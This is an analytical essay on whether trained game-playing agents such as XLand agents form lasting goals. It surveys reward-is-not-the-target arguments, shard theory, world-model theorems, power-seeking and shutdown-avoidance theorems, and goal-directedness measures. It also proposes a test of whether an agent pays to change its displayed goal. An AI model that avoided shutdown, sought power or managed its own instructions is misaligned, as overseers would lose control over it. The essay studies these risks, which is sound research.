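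Even if training does produce search, the search needs an objective, and in XLand the right objective changes with every episode. The simplest design is then a single search procedure that takes its goal from the goal description, which is a goal-conditioned policy. So the argument from variety, if it works, is a reason to expect a general method rather than many habits, but not a reason to expect a lasting goal rather than one supplied each episode. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

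### Why reward need not become the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that if a network has a lasting objective, it need not be reward, even though training selects for reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward makes the robot more likely to recognise rubbish, grab it and head for the bin. Early in training the robot has no thoughts about the button, so training has none to strengthen. If it later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it.

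Turner points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that reliably comes with it. If reward arrives exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin earns as much as one that wants reward. The usual argument that training should favour agents that want reward, because it keeps whatever earns the most, therefore gives no reason to expect one robot over the other. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and it produced people who care about friends and food. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will learn the best possible policy for a reward, but they assume it tries everything often enough, which no agent in a large world does.

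Turner has since narrowed the argument. He no longer says that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, only that it makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He also limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which trained the hide-and-seek players. Critics had objected that other methods work differently. AlphaZero, for example, picks moves by searching for ones that lead to a win.

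Turner's argument seems stronger for XLand than for AdA. The first XLand agents never saw their reward, so they would have had to form the concept of reward on their own. AdA did see its reward. It also trained on a huge range of tasks, and Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they are useful in every task while each specific skill is useful in only a few. "Repeat whatever was followed by reward" would have helped AdA in nearly all its games. Turner replies that a broad curriculum selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. That is true, but an agent could do those activities either for their own sake or to get reward.

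Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, proposes that instead of a desire for reward, an agent has many smaller influences on its decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and over time these become a lasting pull towards friendship. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning systems in general.

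A shard can do much more than a reflex, since it can favour one plan over another. Shard theory therefore fits agents that plan well but have several attractions, like the maze-solver drawn both to cheese and to the top right corner. It also fits Brown and Young's agents, whose attractions to colours and shapes added together. But shards are still loosely defined, and even sympathetic readers have asked for a mathematical version that makes specific predictions. Without one, almost any mixture of behaviour could count as evidence for the theory.

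### Knowing the world without wanting anything from it

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must carry a description of the world inside it. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that an agent can act intelligently without one because the world is its own best model.

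Their theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, in which the rules never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which can be a chain of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between such chains. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

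|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.7, n is 100 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent handles longer chains or fails less often.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push moves a ball onto a mat 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: push the ball 100 times and succeed at most r times, or push it 100 times and succeed more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than 20" when r is 20 and "at most 90" when r is 90. A perfect agent switches when r is around 70, so we can infer the probability from where it switches. An agent with no information about the push couldn't know when to switch.

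None of this requires the agent to prefer anything, because the person asking the questions always supplies the goal as an input. The competence condition also leaves little room for the agent to pursue goals of its own, since an agent that neglected some of the given goals to do so would fail at them too often. It could still have a preference between equally good methods, or one that only matters in situations the given goals don't cover. The theorem also shows only that the information is in the policy. As Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

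XLand doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions. Its agents see only what's in front of them, and their goals can't specify a chain of subgoals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the next step. But the result probably holds under somewhat looser conditions. In their experiments with a random world of 20 states, they recovered quite accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world, and to less general ones. XLand agents very likely know something about how their world works, but we can't infer from that knowledge that they want anything.

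### Would such agents seek power?

The worry about goals is largely a worry about power. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually find it easier to get if it stays switched on and keeps its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this precise for agents that act perfectly. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

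where V*_R(s) is the return that a perfect agent with reward function R would get from s onwards. In other words, power is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the things it might want. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its power rises to 2/3.

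Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or settle in one of three rooms, and cares only about its long-run average reward. It will go wherever the reward is highest. If we assign the same four rewards to the four outcomes in every possible way, each assignment is a different reward function. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. "Most reward functions" in these theorems refers to this kind of count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

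Trained agents aren't perfect, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent doesn't have to be perfect to tend to seek power. It is enough that its decision-making is retargetable, which roughly means that changing what the agent aims for would readily change what it does.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, then consider what training adds. They start with all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, these include both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. Then they put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose shutdown is best under one of these goals, because the shutdown state is worth 1 and each of nine rooms is worth much less. If we swap the values of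 shutdown and one of the rooms, the agent does better to go to that room and collect 1 again and again. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent never visited either state in training. There are nine such swaps, so at least nine goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutting down. With n such rooms, the share of goals that favour carrying on is at least n/(n + 1).

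XLand agents fit these assumptions rather poorly:

| What the power-seeking results assume | Agents trained in XLand |
|---|---|
| The agent has learned a goal (Krakovna and Kramar) | Unknown, and the goal description explains most of what they do |
| Every goal that fits the training is equally likely (Krakovna and Kramar) | Unlikely, since networks pick up some features more easily than others |
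| The agent cares about the distant future | Training ignores everything after the episode ends |
| The agent acts perfectly and sees everything (Turner and colleagues) | They make mistakes and see only what is in front of them |
| The new situation never leads back to familiar states (Krakovna and Kramar) | A shutdown switch in an ordinary XLand world would break this |

The XLand agent's fall into a chasm shows how a trained agent can differ from the perfect agent the theorems describe. Being stuck in a hole leaves few options, so a perfect agent would avoid it under most goals, even if it had never been stuck before.

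Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative reward. This matters because an agent that receives a negative reward on every step could well prefer to shut down. They present all of these as simplifying assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold.

Power would be attractive almost by definition to an agent that wants to satisfy whatever goal it receives but doesn't know what the next one will be. In the meantime, the best it can do is put itself in a position to satisfy as many goals as possible, which is roughly how Turner and colleagues define power. XLand training gave agents no practice at this, because each episode had only one goal. An agent that received a series of goals in one continuing world would have a reason to prepare for later ones.

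Even where the theorems apply, they may not predict much. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), there is some truth in the idea that agents will pursue power, but an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they offer. The paper suggests that the idea will probably be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which agents in a walled yard full of coloured spheres don't have.

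### Every policy maximises something

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that maximises some reward function, and in one sense every agent does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal. One such function gives 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes in the current state and −1 for any action it never takes, so the policy always gets 0, the highest possible reward. This works even for a player that twitches on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

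Saying that an XLand agent "has a utility function" doesn't help us predict what it will do next, because we had to know its policy to write the function down. We can write a reward function in the same way for a policy that always shuts itself down, so the mere existence of one is no reason to expect power-seeking. The claim only becomes informative if we restrict the functions, for example to ones that depend on outcomes, are fairly simple, and keep predicting the agent's behaviour in new situations.

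This is also the main objection to coherence arguments, which say that any agent does best to give consistent values to the things it cares about and maximise the total. For example, an agent that would pay a little to swap a cube for a ball, a ball for a pyramid, and a pyramid for a cube could pay three times and end up with what it started with. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that such arguments still point to a pull towards having goals, even if they don't prove that every agent has them.

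That seems plausible where an agent loses reward by being inconsistent, but in XLand it mostly doesn't. An agent that pursues a purple sphere in one episode and avoids it in the next is following its instructions, and no reward carries over between episodes. Training would discourage an agent from switching goals within an episode, but the agent could avoid switching by sticking to its current instruction.

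### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

If a goal is only worth attributing when it helps to predict behaviour, we can measure how much it helps. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with a quantity they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. We predict the mouse's choices on the assumption that it pursues the cheese with some degree of reliability β:

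p(d) = e^(βU(d)) / [e^(βU(left)) + e^(βU(right))]

where U(d) is the value of going in direction d. At β = 0 we predict a coin toss, and as β grows we predict a mouse that never misses. MEG is the average log-probability that the best choice of β gives to what the mouse actually does, minus the score for a random guess.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from chance.

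A mouse that always goes left scores 0, because it gets the cheese half the time and no value of β predicts its choices better than a coin toss. But if we let U reward being on the left, the same mouse scores 0.69. So the measure avoids trivial goals only if we restrict the candidates sensibly, for instance to goals about cheese. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses a stricter definition that gives less weight to complicated utility functions. In principle this deals with the bottle cap, but computing it would require maximizing over all utility functions.

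For an XLand agent, a fixed goal like "hold a purple sphere" would presumably score close to 0 over many games, and "satisfy the current description" would score highly. That would be useful evidence against a fixed concrete goal, but a low score can also come from incompetence. An agent that walks the wrong way may not care about the target, or may be mistaken about where the target is.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate these by studying both behaviour and internal representations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked a language model with about 20 billion weights to walk to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, but a useless key distracted it. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It may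 have learned from human text that keys matter in games, but that can't explain why the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained from scratch collected keys.

The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's apparent internal map of the grid, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average across grid sizes, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. That suggests many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the 58% must be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in a fairly open grid. Editing the model's activations changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so it's still unclear whether the model uses the map they found. The same method would be worth trying on an XLand agent, whose internal map of its surroundings must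 often be wrong.

### A choice that training never offered

The agent might want the displayed goal satisfied, whatever it is, or it might take on the displayed goal and want that. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation we test, so measuring that behaviour better can't separate them. We need to add a situation where the agent can change the display, as the lever in the imaginary yard allowed.

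Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for satisfying the goal shown on its display. The display shows goal B, which the agent can satisfy 30% of the time. It can switch the display to goal A, which it can satisfy 90% of the time, but switching reduces its reward by 0.1.

| What the agent wants | Value of leaving the display alone | Value of paying to show A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The displayed goal satisfied, whatever it is | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Pays |
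| B, because the display asked for B | 0.3 | At most 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | Doesn't pay |
| Reward, which depends on the display | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Pays |
| Reward, which depends on B whatever the display shows | 0.3 | At most 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | Doesn't pay |

An agent that gives something up to influence which goal it is shown has a unified goal, and a rather worrying one. It treats its instructions as something to manage and would prefer people to ask for easy things. If the agent won't give anything up, it leaves the choice of goal to whoever controls the display.

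Varying the penalty for changing the display would help rule out habit. An agent that weighs the outcomes should accept a penalty of up to 0.6, where both options are worth 0.3, and refuse a larger one. An agent that changes the display because it resembles a switch from training probably wouldn't stop at that threshold. If the agent can see its reward, we can also keep the reward tied to B. An agent that wants reward should stop accepting the penalty once it learns this, while one that wants the display satisfied should continue.

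The XLand agents never faced such a choice, because nothing they did could change their goal description. Two agents that would choose differently could have earned exactly the same reward in every training game, so training didn't settle which description fits. The test that replaced their goal mid-episode didn't settle it either, because the agents had no control over the switch.

Designers could settle whether the agent changes the display by including that choice in training. If the reward followed the displayed goal, changing the display would earn 0.8 instead of 0.3, so the agent would learn to change it. If the reward still depended on the original goal, the agent would learn to leave the display alone.

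Without such training, the outcome could depend on a small detail of how the network evaluates its options. Suppose it imagines the result of each action and estimates how good that result would be. If it reads the goal from the imagined display, showing A looks like a great improvement. If it instead judges every imagined result by the goal on the current display, showing A looks like a waste of 0.1. Both designs are about equally simple, and they behave identically in a world where the display never changes.
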